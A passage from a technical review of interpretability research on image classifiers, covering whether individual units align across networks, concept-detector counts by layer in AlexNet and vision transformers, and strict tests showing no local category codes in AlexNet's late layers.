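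*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) introduces a measure of agreement between the units of two layers. If the layers are the same size, each unit in one is paired with a different unit in the other, and the pairs are chosen to give the highest average correlation across images. If the sizes differ, a unit's match can be split among several partners. Khosla and Williams then gradually rotated one layer's activations and measured the agreement again. If only the overall arrangement of activations mattered, the rotation should make no difference.

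Agreement between networks fell steadily as Khosla and Williams rotated the layer. This happened in early and late convolutional layers, and between networks that differed in their starting weights, design or training data. The effect is visible in AlexNet's first layer, where many filters are clear edge detectors and a random rotation turns them into patterns with hardly any edges. But Khosla and Williams add that most hidden units have no obvious meaning. Units can therefore match across networks without representing anything a person would name.

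In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) trained pairs of networks on ImageNet from different starting weights, matched the units in each pair of corresponding layers, and compared agreement across layers. The ranges below give the lowest and highest agreement among the convolutional layers.

| Network | Agreement between units | Agreement after a random rotation |
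|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.20–0.72 | 0.15–0.58 |
| ResNet50 | 0.23–0.79 | 0.14–0.74 |
| VGG16 | 0.29–0.75 | 0.18–0.60 |
| VGG19 | 0.29–0.80 | 0.17–0.56 |

Agreement was highest in the earliest layers and declined with depth. Rotation lowered it in nearly every layer. A ResNet50 trained without class labels showed the same decline with depth, and rotation lowered its average agreement by 15%. As with Bird's autoencoders, the alignment between activations and units evidently doesn't depend on class targets. In vision transformers, however, rotation made no measurable difference to agreement for the activations that summarise the whole image.

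Brown and colleagues are more sceptical that networks converge on the same units. When they made the layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 up to 32 times wider, agreement between networks stayed about the same. In all but the narrowest networks, two trained networks agreed less than two untrained ones. Kapoor and colleagues, in contrast, generally found more agreement after training. The studies used different networks, images and scores, but width may also contribute to the different results. A very wide untrained layer contains so many random units that each is likely to have a close counterpart in another such layer, and training can only disturb these accidental matches.

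Brown and colleagues found that networks do not work equally well with every set of directions. They took a network with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, randomly rotated the sums in its first layer before the activation function, froze that layer and retrained the rest. They then did the same to the second layer, and so on upwards. Even after retraining, the network did about as badly as if the rotated layers had never been trained. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error, more so for deeper layers.

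*Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks* (Srivastava, Williams and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different method. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10 while pushing the units in one layer either towards or away from those of a reference network. Pushing towards the reference gave higher accuracy than pushing away at every layer, and the gap was wider for deeper layers.

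So deeper layers agree less between networks, but interfering with their units does more harm. Both can be true if many different sets of units work well in deep layers but random mixtures of them do not. The increase in harm with depth may also be partly an artefact, because after Brown and colleagues rotated and fixed a deep layer, only a few layers above it could still adapt. In the other experiment, the accuracy gap could come as much from the harm of avoiding good units as from any benefit of copying them.

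Some of the disagreement between networks in deep layers probably comes from earlier layers. When Brown and colleagues gave two networks identical, fixed early blocks, agreement in the layers above rose substantially, and two blocks were enough. Deep layers may end up using different units partly because they receive different inputs.

### Why a hard task might force the same units

In *Contravariance Theory*, named for the idea that harder tasks have fewer solutions, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) offer a mathematical reason for networks to align. They distinguish weak alignment, where a linear map plus a constant turns one layer's sums into another's, from strong alignment, which rules out the rotations that weak alignment allows and requires individual units to match except for a scaling factor.

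Their central theorem is that weak alignment in two successive layers forces strong alignment in the lower one. The argument relies on the sharp bend in the ReLU. Suppose network A applies ReLUs to $z_1$ and $z_2$, while network B applies them to $z_1 + z_2$ and $z_1 - z_2$. The two sets of ReLU inputs are weakly aligned, but A's outputs bend along the lines $z_1 = 0$ and $z_2 = 0$, while B's bend along the lines $z_1 = \pm z_2$. A linear map of the outputs can't move these bends, so the next layers can't be weakly aligned.

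The theorem covers only units that the network uses. A ReLU unit counts as used if its summed input is above zero for some inputs and below zero for others, and if it has a nonzero weight into the next layer. If a layer of $d$ units needs at least $m$ used units to solve the task to a given accuracy, then at least $m/d$ of its units must have counterparts in the other network. For example, if $m$ were 1,000 and $d$ were 4,096, at least 24% of the layer's units would have counterparts.

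A further theorem, which Yamins and Nayebi call zippering, requires weak alignment only at the end of the network. Two networks that have learned the same task well should meet this condition, because their outputs should be similar. If their layers also contain no redundant units, strong alignment spreads backwards from layer to layer, except for an extremely rare set of weights. It is still unknown whether real networks have so little redundancy. Many of the networks that Gale and colleagues trained with heavy dropout had several local codes for the same class, which is the kind of duplication the theorem excludes.

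Kapoor and colleagues think their results count against contravariance, because most of the similarity between networks appeared in the first pass through the training data, long before accuracy levelled off. But they tracked similarity with a measure that ignores rotations, so their results show that the overall arrangement of activations became similar early, but don't show when individual units did. The exception they found in vision transformers is easier to reconcile with the theory. The activations they measured come from the part of a transformer that carries information from block to block, where no function acts on each unit separately, and the theorem doesn't guarantee shared units there.

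### Predictions for low, middle and penultimate layers

Bird's explanation alone does not predict how single-unit codes vary with depth. AlexNet applies the same ReLU in conv1, conv5 and fc7, so the individual units are privileged directions in all three layers. Differences between the layers must therefore come from what there is to encode at each depth.

Strong alignment with single units can occur without category codes. This is clearest in the low layers, where units agree best across networks but respond to edges and colours that occur in every category.

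Contravariance predicts that networks will share units in the middle layers if the task is hard enough, but it doesn't predict what those units respond to. Two networks could agree perfectly on a unit that is active for both buses and trams. Zhou and Klindt's proof does not apply to these layers, because it assumes that a linear output reads the layer directly. One could still apply its reasoning informally and expect units for wheels or wing patterns where a layer has about as many units as features to encode. Nobody knows how many features a layer like conv5 has to encode.

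Their proof does apply to the penultimate layer, where it favours units for latent variables over units for classes. It also requires exactly as many units as variables. In their main setting, 1,000 classes allow at most 999 variables, but fc7 has 4,096 units, so the proof doesn't determine what those units should encode.

Contravariance guarantees the most agreement near the output. In its approximate form, each step backwards multiplies the possible mismatch by a factor that depends on the network. If the factor were 2, a mismatch at the output could be eight times as large three layers earlier. Kapoor and colleagues measured the opposite trend, with the best agreement in the earliest layers. The theorem sets only a minimum, so this result is consistent with it, but it suggests that something else produces most of the agreement in low layers. Natural images are full of edges, so detecting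 edges is useful to any network that learns from them, whatever its task.

A code in fc7 lines up with single units because of fc7's own ReLU, not the one-hot targets. One-hot targets single out the output units, but in Massion and colleagues' analysis, rotating the targets made no difference to the best activations in the layer below. Bird, however, suspects that one-hot targets could add a second privileged basis in the penultimate layer, and used autoencoders partly to avoid this complication. A direct test would be to remove fc7's ReLU, keep the one-hot targets and count the local codes again. If the codes disappeared while accuracy stayed the same, the ReLU rather than the targets would be responsible for them.

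## Concept detectors counted layer by layer in image networks

If every layer of AlexNet favours single units equally, the way to compare depths is by what the units in each layer respond to. Between 2014 and 2017, a group at MIT did this for the convolutional layers of several image networks by labelling the units and counting the labels. The labels are concepts such as "lamp", "striped" or "blue", which are often not the categories the networks were trained to recognise.

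### How Network Dissection labels a unit

Network Dissection, published by Bau and colleagues in 2017, uses images already labelled for 1,197 concepts instead of the paid raters Zhou and colleagues used in 2014. It marks the regions where a channel's activation is in its top 0.5%, and counts the channel as a detector for a concept if the intersection over union (IoU) of those regions and the concept's labelled regions exceeds 0.04. A channel that exceeds this threshold for several concepts is labelled with the best match.

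A layer's score is the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. Ten channels that detect sky therefore count as one "unique detector".

The results depend on which concepts the vocabulary includes. A channel that responds to a missing concept gets no label, or the label of something similar. Raters called one conv4 unit "windows", for instance, while the automatic label was "chequered". The vocabulary includes "dog" but not the individual breeds that ImageNet treats as separate categories, so the method cannot show whether a channel responds to only one breed.

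### From colours to objects in AlexNet

The most detailed counts are for an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs in 205 scene categories such as kitchens and coasts. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) sorted its units by type in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. They counted a unit if raters accepted a description of it that other raters had written. The last row gives the share of these units for which raters also accepted the automatic label.

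| | conv1 | conv2 | conv3 | conv4 | conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Object part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Automatic label accepted | 37% | 56% | 54% | 59% | 71% |

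Colours and textures account for nearly all the described units in conv1 and most of those in conv2. Object units make up 2% of all units in conv1, 9% in conv2, 28% in conv3, 33% in conv4 and 45% in conv5. Conv4 has the largest number of object units, but only because it has more units overall than conv5. The share rises most between conv2 and conv3, so object units start to become common in the middle layers.

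The share of units with a clear theme that raters can describe changes much less with depth, which mainly affects what the units respond to. In the 2014 survey, about 60% of the units in each layer passed the 75% precision mark.

The automatic labels are least reliable in the low layers, partly because the vocabulary has few words for what those units detect. Automatic counts could therefore rise with depth partly because the labels improve, although the raters' own descriptions also shift from colours to objects. Both methods also use only a unit's strongest activations, and Gale and colleagues (2020) questioned whether such "object detectors" pass stricter tests.

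### The layers left out

Network Dissection needs an activation map, which the units in AlexNet's fc6 and fc7 do not produce. The raters in 2014 also judged no units beyond the pooled output of conv5. Both surveys therefore leave out the penultimate layer, where Gale and colleagues had predicted few local codes.

GoogLeNet, ResNet and DenseNet partly fill this gap. They average each channel of the last convolutional layer over the whole image and pass the averages straight to the output layer, so their last convolutional layer is the penultimate layer apart from the averaging. VGG-16 does not fill the gap because, like AlexNet, it has two fully connected hidden layers after its last convolutional layer.

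Zhou, Bau and colleagues compared the designs at the last convolutional layer and found the most unique detectors in ResNet, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. In the networks they surveyed at several depths, including ResNet and GoogLeNet, higher layers had more object and scene detectors, with no sign of a drop just below the one-hot output. But the ranking of designs also reflects width, since the last convolutional layer has 2,048 channels in their ResNet and 256 in AlexNet. VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of channels.

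They also changed AlexNet by removing fc6 and fc7, widening conv5 from 256 to 768 channels, and connecting the channel averages directly to the output. Accuracy changed by only about half a percentage point, while conv5 gained many unique detectors. Concept detectors can evidently form in a layer next to a one-hot output, but that position may not encourage them, because the extra channels could explain the whole gain. Keeping conv5 at 256 channels would have separated the effect of position from the effect of width.

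### Rotating the units of conv5

Bau and colleagues tested an earlier finding that random combinations of units look just as meaningful as single units. If so, we would learn little about a particular unit from its label.

Applying a random rotation to the 256 activations at each position of conv5 in the scene network produced 256 mixtures of the original units. Network Dissection found 80% fewer unique detectors among the mixtures than among the original units. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. Zhou, Bau and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet. The number of unique detectors fell in both, and fell further in the one trained on scenes, which had more to begin with.

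To confirm that the rotation removed no information, they froze a scene network up to the pooled conv5 output and retrained the three layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. Brown and colleagues' networks did not recover from rotated layers, but those rotations came before the activation function. Here the rotation came after the ReLU and pooling, so the features already existed and the next layer could unmix them.

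The test is good evidence that concepts line up with conv5's units more than with random directions, as one would expect from a privileged basis. It does not show that any unit represents a whole concept, because it uses the same loose threshold. A network also does not need this alignment to be accurate. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors but slightly raised accuracy, from 50.0% to 50.5%.

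Removing dropout from AlexNet's fully connected layers led conv5 to develop more texture detectors and fewer object detectors. Heavy dropout also went with more local codes in the 2018 simulations, but there it acted on the layer that contained the codes rather than on the layers above it.

### Object units without object targets

The scene network had one-hot targets for 205 kinds of place, yet its conv5 layer had 114 object units and only 21 scene units. The object units cannot be copies of output units, because no output unit represents an object such as a bed or a lamp.

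Object units are better understood as units for parts of a scene. Zhou and colleagues removed labelled objects from pictures one at a time, each time choosing the object whose removal least reduced the score for the correct category, until the network misclassified the scene. In bedrooms, the bed was among the last objects left in 87% of cases. But a bed can also appear in a hotel room or a nursery, so a bed unit is not a local code for bedrooms. A layer of object units is a distributed code for the output categories, just as a layer of letter units is a distributed code for words.

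Which objects get units depends on how useful they are for recognising scenes. The number of units for an object had a correlation of 0.54 with how often the object appeared in a set of labelled scenes, and of 0.84 with how often it was the most informative object for recognising a scene category. Common or varied objects had several units. Fifteen units responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp unit responded to a different type of lamp.

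Most of the categories an AlexNet learns from ImageNet are objects. If the training categories determined what kind of concept conv5 units detect, this network should have more object units than the scene network. It had fewer, along with more units for object parts. The specific things its units detected did reflect the training categories to some extent, since 15 of the 256 units responded to dogs and several more to dogs' legs or bodies. But ImageNet divides dogs into more than a hundred breeds and has no general "dog" category, so a dog unit helps the network recognize every breed without identifying a particular one.

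Retraining a network on new categories can change units three layers below the output without turning them into copies of the output. When Zhou, Bau and colleagues retrained the ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 conv5 units still detected the same concept. Among the others, a unit for white dogs became a waterfall unit, and two other dog units began responding to horses and cows. Retraining a scene network on ImageNet turned several of its units into dog detectors.

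The same group also examined twelve self-supervised networks, nearly all versions of AlexNet, which learn from pictures or videos without human labels. Their tasks included solving jigsaw puzzles, adding colour to grey pictures and predicting a scene's sound. The networks had many texture detectors but relatively few object detectors, and the colouring network, which saw only grey pictures, had almost no colour detectors.

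The need to tell objects or scenes apart is a more likely cause of object units than one-hot targets are. Some self-supervised tasks also have one-hot targets. In the usual jigsaw task, for example, the network chooses the correct arrangement from a fixed list. A network trained to write captions also developed many object detectors, even though its targets were sentences. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of target format, because the networks also differ in training data and task difficulty.

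### Recent surveys and vision transformers

Small filters limit what the low layers of a convolutional network can detect, but vision transformers do not have this limit. A vision transformer cuts a picture into patches and represents each patch as a list of numbers, known as the residual stream. A series of blocks then updates these lists. Each block has an attention step, which exchanges information between patches, and a small network called an MLP, which processes each patch separately. Attention lets even the first block combine information from the whole picture, so that block could in principle detect objects.

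The word "unit" is also less clear here. *IRIS* (2026), a study of how transformers respond to the orientation of lines, tests both the individual numbers in the residual stream and the neurons inside the MLPs. Only the MLP neurons have an activation function that acts on each one separately.

Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, surveyed all 12 blocks of four vision transformers and five layers of a ResNet. They used CLIP-Dissect, which uses CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions, to match a unit's most activating images with words from a list of 20,000. The method therefore needs neither outlined regions nor activation maps. Colours were the main type of label in the first block, textures were prominent in the middle, and objects, animals and plants dominated late blocks. The ResNet followed the same order. Since the order also appears in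 transformers, small filters are not the only reason that low layers specialise in simple features.

The transformers' early blocks had units for fewer than 100 different concepts, and the late blocks had units for roughly twice as many. Early blocks had many duplicates, such as 19 units labelled "green" in the first block of one model. The survey cannot show whether deeper blocks have more selective units, because Dorszewski and colleagues kept only units whose match was better than the average for their layer, which left about 310 to 330 of the 768 units in every block. The units were also MLP outputs, which enter the residual stream without a further activation function.

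Two of the transformers complicate the 2017 result on self-supervised training. DINOv2, which learned from 142 million images without human labels, had one of the highest shares of animal and plant units in its late blocks. In a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches, almost half of the labelled middle-layer units were for textures and materials. Training without labels can produce units for kinds of things as well as textures, depending on the task.

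*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) used human ratings to compare single units with features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that re-describes a layer's activations using a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The raters judged 640 samples per layer without knowing which type they were rating, and 16 non-experts repeated the task. Both groups found the features clearly easier to interpret than single units in every layer. This fits the residual stream's lack of a privileged basis.

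Ratings were generally higher in the early and late layers than in the middle ones, where features often represented abstract things like vanishing points or the gap between two objects. This doesn't support the idea that middle layers are the best place for single-unit codes, but it isn't strong evidence against it either, because a unit can be hard to describe and still separate one category from the rest.

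A survey of four convolutional networks appears to show the opposite trend with depth. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) tested whether units responded more strongly to image patches with certain measurable properties. The share of unit-property pairs that passed fell from 40% in middle layers to 27% further up and 12% in deep layers. But the properties were low-level, such as edges and textures, and most of the patches showed only background. If deeper units respond more to objects, fewer pairs should pass in deep layers. Dalal and colleagues also had a language model choose the properties to test at each depth, so the three figures do not cover the same properties.

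Network size matters as well as depth. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for MLP neurons that had a close match in a separately trained model. In vision models of 80 million to 5 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. A model with ten times as many neurons would therefore have only three to five times as many matches.

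They then had GPT-5.4 judge whether each neuron's top 20 images shared a single visual feature. In larger models, this was true of more of the matched neurons and fewer of the others. A layer's average could hide this split, since a layer could gain selective units as models grow while its typical unit became less selective. Like the precision measure, this judgement uses only the top images, so it has the same weakness.

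### Category-selective units without training

Some selectivity exists before a network is trained. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave AlexNet random weights and showed it grey pictures of faces, scrambled faces, hands, horns, flowers and chairs. They counted a unit as face-selective if it responded significantly more to faces than to the other pictures (p < 0.001). They treated each position in a channel's map as a separate unit, which gives conv5 43,264 units instead of 256.

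| Layer | Face-selective units in untrained networks |
|---|---|
| conv1 | 0.008% |
| conv2 | 0.047% |
| conv3 | 0.491% |
| conv4 | 0.534% |
| conv5 | 0.579% |

Baek and colleagues did not correct for the number of units tested. At their significance threshold, about 0.05% of units would appear to favour faces by chance, so the figures for conv1 and conv2 are no higher than expected from false positives. The figure for conv5 is more than ten times as high. The units also responded more to new sets of faces than to other objects, which false positives would not do.

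The number of category-selective units can therefore rise with depth without any learning. Each layer combines a wider area of the picture and adds another non-linear step, which is apparently enough to make a few random units respond more strongly to a face-like arrangement. When the researchers tested all 1,000 ImageNet categories, they found selective units for only 39, mostly categories whose pictures already formed a compact group in conv5's activations.

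Networks trained on ImageNet with extra face pictures had fewer face-selective units than untrained networks, but the remaining units were more selective. When most faces were removed from the training pictures, both the number of face-selective units and their selectivity fell. The number of units that pass a loose threshold can therefore fall while the most selective units become more selective, so a comparison of layers needs both the number of selective units and how selective they are.

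The choice of pictures also affects these counts. *Rethinking category-selectivity in human visual cortex* (2024) criticises studies of brains and networks for inferring selectivity from a narrow set of stimuli. A unit that responds more strongly to faces than to hands, horns, flowers and chairs might respond to clocks or footballs as strongly as it does to faces. The ImageNet test is broader, but it still compares averages, so a unit can pass even if its activations for the category overlap with those for other categories.

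Agreement between networks also needs to be compared with an untrained baseline. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports that untrained networks share many dimensions of their activations with one another, far more than expected by chance. But these dimensions predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out only 35% of the time, compared with 44% for trained networks and 33% for guessing. The baseline is much lower for single neurons. Dravid and colleagues found very few matches between untrained models, and the number did not grow steadily with model size. Random weights can account for a few face-selective units and some shared structure, but not for the many matched neurons in large trained models.

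## Strict tests of the last hidden layers of image classifiers

Counts of concept detectors depend on loose thresholds, which a few units can pass even before training. In 2020, Gale and colleagues applied stricter tests to the last three hidden layers of AlexNet (conv5, fc6 and the penultimate layer, fc7). Their 2018 simulations had led them to expect local codes in the middle layers but not in the penultimate one, a prediction that the 2020 tests can check in a deep network.

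### No local codes in conv5, fc6 or fc7

They ran all 1.3 million ImageNet training photographs through a pretrained AlexNet and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. Excluding the errors makes local codes easier to find, because a moth misclassified as a Monarch probably activates the network's Monarch units too. To save time, they measured a random sample of the units in each layer.

None of the 5,210 sampled units was a local code. The sample covered only 55% of fc7, but if fc7 had contained five local codes, the chance of missing them all would have been about 2%. The other measures gave very different results for the same units. In the table, precision is the share of a unit's 100 most activating images that belonged to the most common category among them.

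| | conv5 | fc6 | fc7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units tested | 233 | 2,738 | 2,239 |
| Local codes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean CCMAS for the highest category | 0.49 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Mean CCMAS for the second-highest category | 0.46 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Highest CCMAS (precision of the same unit) | 0.75 (0.05) | 0.93 (0.01) | 0.94 (0.11) |
| Highest precision (CCMAS of the same unit) | 0.77 (0.55) | 0.95 (0.92) | 0.97 (0.90) |

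In fc7, 1,487 units (two thirds of the sample) had a CCMAS above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The highest recall at perfect precision in any layer was 0.08, for fc7.255, a unit that favours Monarch butterflies. At least one photograph of something else therefore activated this unit more strongly than 92% of the Monarch photographs did.

CCMAS gives such high scores here because many units are inactive for most images. A unit's average activation for images outside its top category is then close to zero, so a modest average for the top category is enough for a high score. The unit with the highest CCMAS, fc7.31, had at most 11 images from any one category among the 100 that activated it most.

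The scores for the second-highest category confirm that these units do not single out one category. A CCMAS of 0.85 means that a unit's average activation for a category is about 12 times its average for all other categories, and 0.83 means about 11 times, so a typical fc7 unit responds almost as strongly to its second category as to its first. Unit fc7.0, for example, scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, while orangutans, the most common category, made up 14% of its top images.

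The results agree with the 2018 prediction for the penultimate layer, fc7, which had no local codes, but not for the middle layers, since conv5 and fc6 had none either. The graded measures do not dip in fc7. Its mean CCMAS is about the same as fc6's, and it contains the unit with the highest recall at perfect precision.

The large rise in CCMAS between conv5 and fc6 may mostly reflect how often units are silent. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, found that such trends depend on the measure. They applied four measures of face selectivity to five convolutional layers of a VGG-16 trained to recognise both faces and objects. Only the index that compares average responses to faces and other things as a ratio, much as CCMAS does, rose clearly with depth. By that index, up to 20% of units were face-selective, compared with at most 3% by each of the other three measures.

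This test would have missed any selectively off units, but the fully connected layers probably contain few of them, because such a unit would have to be active for every image outside its category. The unit examined most closely, fc6.1199, is inactive for 83% of all images.

### A unit that seems to detect butterflies

Unit fc6.1199 is a Monarch detector by the standard Zhou and colleagues used in 2014, which requires a precision of 0.75. Of the 60 photographs that activate it most strongly, 59 show Monarchs, a precision of 0.98. Its CCMAS is 0.92.

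Across all 1,241 correctly classified Monarchs, the unit's activations range from 0 to 95, with a mean of 39, and 72 of the images do not activate it at all. A threshold just below the 60 highest activations admits only one image from another class but misses 95% of the Monarchs. The unit reaches its maximum informedness of 0.82 at a much lower threshold, but most of the images above that threshold are not Monarchs.

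Gale and colleagues conclude that the unit responds to unknown features that are more common in Monarchs than in other categories. This description fits the data better than "butterfly detector", although the features must be very common in Monarchs for the informedness to be so high.

The most selective units in the study are Monarch units, probably not by chance. AlexNet classified about 95% of its Monarch training images correctly, compared with just over half of all training images. Monarchs all have nearly the same wing pattern, which few other categories resemble. Reliable and distinctive features of this kind produced local codes in the 2018 simulations, but even for Monarchs, AlexNet's units fell short of the strict standard.

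### How many false alarms to expect

Unit 3290, another Monarch unit, had the highest informedness in the study, at 0.91. Gale and colleagues report that over 99% of the images above its best threshold were not Monarchs, and that for every unit they tested, at least 96% of such images came from outside the unit's category. They treat these figures as strong evidence against object detectors, but high percentages are almost unavoidable when so many of the images belong to other categories.

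The set has about 580 other images for every Monarch. Given that ratio, Powers's formula for precision gives the share of images above any threshold that are not Monarchs. The table shows four ways to reach an informedness of 0.91.

| Monarchs above the threshold | Other images above the threshold | Share of outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| 1,241 (100%) | 64,827 (9%) | 98.1% |
| 1,179 (95%) | 28,812 (4%) | 96.1% |
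| 1,142 (92%) | 7,203 (1%) | 86.3% |
| 1,132 (91.2%) | 1,441 (0.2%) | 56.0% |

Non-Monarchs will make up most of the images above a unit's threshold unless the unit responds to fewer than about one in 600 of them. Even if a unit responded to 99% of Monarchs and only 1% of other images, 85% of the images above its threshold would not be Monarchs.

The calculation also shows that the paper's figure of over 99% is too high. At an informedness of 0.91, images from other classes can make up at most 98.1% of those above the threshold, and a share above 99% requires an informedness below 0.83. The figure is slightly too high for fc6.1199 as well. Because 72 Monarch images do not activate that unit, no threshold above zero can include more than 94% of the Monarchs, which limits the share of other classes to about 98.7%. The figure would be correct for fc6.1199 if it counted every image that activates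 the unit at all, since about 99.1% of those are not Monarchs.

These corrections do not affect the finding that there are no local codes, but they weaken the broader claim that AlexNet has no object detectors. Gale and colleagues acknowledge that this claim depends on how one defines a detector. One standard they consider reasonable is that, at some threshold, a unit should have more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, so that recall and precision are both above one half. Unit fc6.1199 does not meet both conditions at either threshold they describe, because recall for Monarchs is too low at one and precision is too low at the other, but it might meet them at a threshold in between.

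Maximum informedness is a poor guide to that threshold because it allows up to 580 more images from other classes for each additional Monarch. Oikarinen and colleagues tested a rescaled version of informedness, which they call inverse balanced accuracy, alongside other selectivity measures. When they deleted half of a label's instances at random, this score fell noticeably for only 64% of units, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, fell noticeably for 96%. Reporting that area for AlexNet's units, or the best recall at 50% precision, would answer the question more directly.

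A unit can also be useful without being a detector. When unit 3290 is above its threshold, the odds that the image shows a Monarch rise from about 1 in 580 to at least 1 in 52, about an 11-fold increase. Three such units with independent errors would multiply the odds by more than 1,300 and make a Monarch more likely than not. Real units make related errors, so the network would need more than three, but a distributed code can be accurate in this way even though each of its units produces mostly false alarms.

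### What people see in synthesised images

Researchers also judge units by looking at images synthesised to activate them strongly. Some of these images clearly resemble objects. One conv5 unit in AlexNet produced images that look like lighthouses. To test how common this is, Gale and colleagues used a second network to generate 100 varied, realistic-looking images for each unit and arranged them in a panel. Five or six volunteers viewed each panel and said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common and, if so, what it was.

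| | conv5 | fc6 | Output (fc8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shown | 256 | 2,048 | 995 |
| "Yes" answers | 21.7% | 21.0% | 71.2% |
| Units with at least 80% "yes" answers | 4.3% | 3.1% | 59.3% |
| Named object matched the most activating photograph | 34% | 23% | 95% |
| Named object matched the category with the highest CCMAS | 0% | 19% | 95% |

The last two rows cover only units with at least 80% "yes" answers, of which conv5 has about 11. Volunteers saw dogs in the images for conv5.183, and the photograph that activated it most showed a retriever, but the unit's highest CCMAS was for monitors. Agreement about what an image shows is therefore weak evidence that a hidden unit selects that category.

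The method can miss many category units. Training assigns each output unit one category, but volunteers consistently saw an object in the images for only 59% of these units. If hidden category units were equally hard to recognise, the true shares of category units would be about 7% in conv5 and 5% in fc6, which is still low. The study did not include fc7, so it provides no evidence about the penultimate layer.

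The conv5 result contrasts with the result for the scene-trained AlexNet, where raters described 45% of the units as responding to objects. Those raters saw real photographs, and the network had learned different categories, so the two percentages are not directly comparable. Photographs that activate a unit may contain a whole object even if the unit responds to only part of it.

### Bus detectors in GoogLeNet and VGG-16

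To see whether the results held beyond AlexNet, Gale and colleagues examined 49 units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors: 25 in a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, 17 in a GoogLeNet trained on scenes and 7 in a VGG-16 trained on scenes. They tested these units on 100 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Three of the categories are kinds of bus, so 300 of the 100,000 photographs counted as buses.

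Nearly every bus activated the units, and all 49 had a higher average activation for buses than for other images. But most also responded to a large share of the other images, between 22% and 71% in VGG-16 and between 38% and 97% in the two GoogLeNets. No unit had more than 58 buses among its 100 most activating images. In the ImageNet-trained GoogLeNet, the channel with the best Network Dissection score for buses had no buses in its top 100.

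The best unit in VGG-16 had 53 buses in its top 100 photographs, about 177 times as many as expected by chance, given a base rate of only 0.3% of photographs that counted as buses. Some apparent false alarms may also be correct, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. A picture labelled "traffic light" can have a bus in the background, which Network Dissection would count but this test would not.

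The check shows that a unit can pass the 0.04 threshold without being selective for whole images. But it provides little evidence about the penultimate layer, because all 49 units come from lower layers.

### Why AlexNet lacks the codes that theory predicts

In theory, each unit in a fully collapsed ReLU layer without output biases responds to at most one category. If fc7 were such a layer, a typical unit would output zero for at least 99.9% of images, given 1,000 categories of similar size. But fc7 units typically responded almost equally to the two categories that activated them most.

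Incomplete training is probably the main reason. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) describes collapse as typically appearing once training error is at or near zero, but AlexNet still misclassified nearly half of its training images.

In the experiments by Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, the number of silent units fell at first and rose only in the final phase of training. On CIFAR-100, an average of only 227 of 4,096 units were silent for a given category partway through training, far fewer than earlier or later. If AlexNet followed a similar course, its training may have stopped while its units were still shared among the most categories.

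Having 1,000 categories could slow the process further. A network that still confuses ImageNet's many dog breeds probably uses the same units for several of them. The theory treats all categories as equally different, so it does not predict when similar ones would stop sharing units.

Dropout is a less likely explanation, because the rate AlexNet used barely changed the number of local codes in the 2018 simulations.

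AlexNet does not meet the theory's conditions, so the absence of local codes in fc7 is weak evidence against the theory. It also does not show that one-hot targets suppress local codes, since conv5 and fc6 had none either and Gale and colleagues did not train a version with other targets. Their explanation is that a classifier, unlike the recurrent memory networks, never has to hold several items at once. They add that the memory networks were much smaller, which could account for the difference.

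### Tests on newer classifiers

More recent studies have measured hit rates and false-positive rates for units near the output, though rarely with the full strict test. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) argues that one needs to know not only whether a unit responds to what its label describes but also how often it responds to other things.

In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026) retrained InceptionV3, a 2015 network design, on ten scene categories and examined a fully connected layer of 64 units. For each unit, a program compared the objects in images that strongly activated the unit with those in images that barely activated it, and proposed a label. They then collected pictures from the web for each label and confirmed the label if at least 80% of its pictures activated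 the unit. Of the 64 units, 32 had a confirmed label.

| Unit's label | Active for pictures of the label | Active for other pictures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dishwasher | 96% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Crosswalk | 81% | 23% | 0.58 |
| Skyscraper (unit 43) | 100% | 67% | 0.33 |
| Pole, handrail | 85% | 70% | 0.15 |

The difference is the informedness at the study's fixed threshold. Of the 32 units, the dishwasher unit scored best and the handrail unit worst. A higher threshold might improve some scores, but it could not turn most of these units into local codes. Every unit except number 43 missed some pictures of its own label while responding to at least 23% of the other pictures, so its activations for the two groups overlap.

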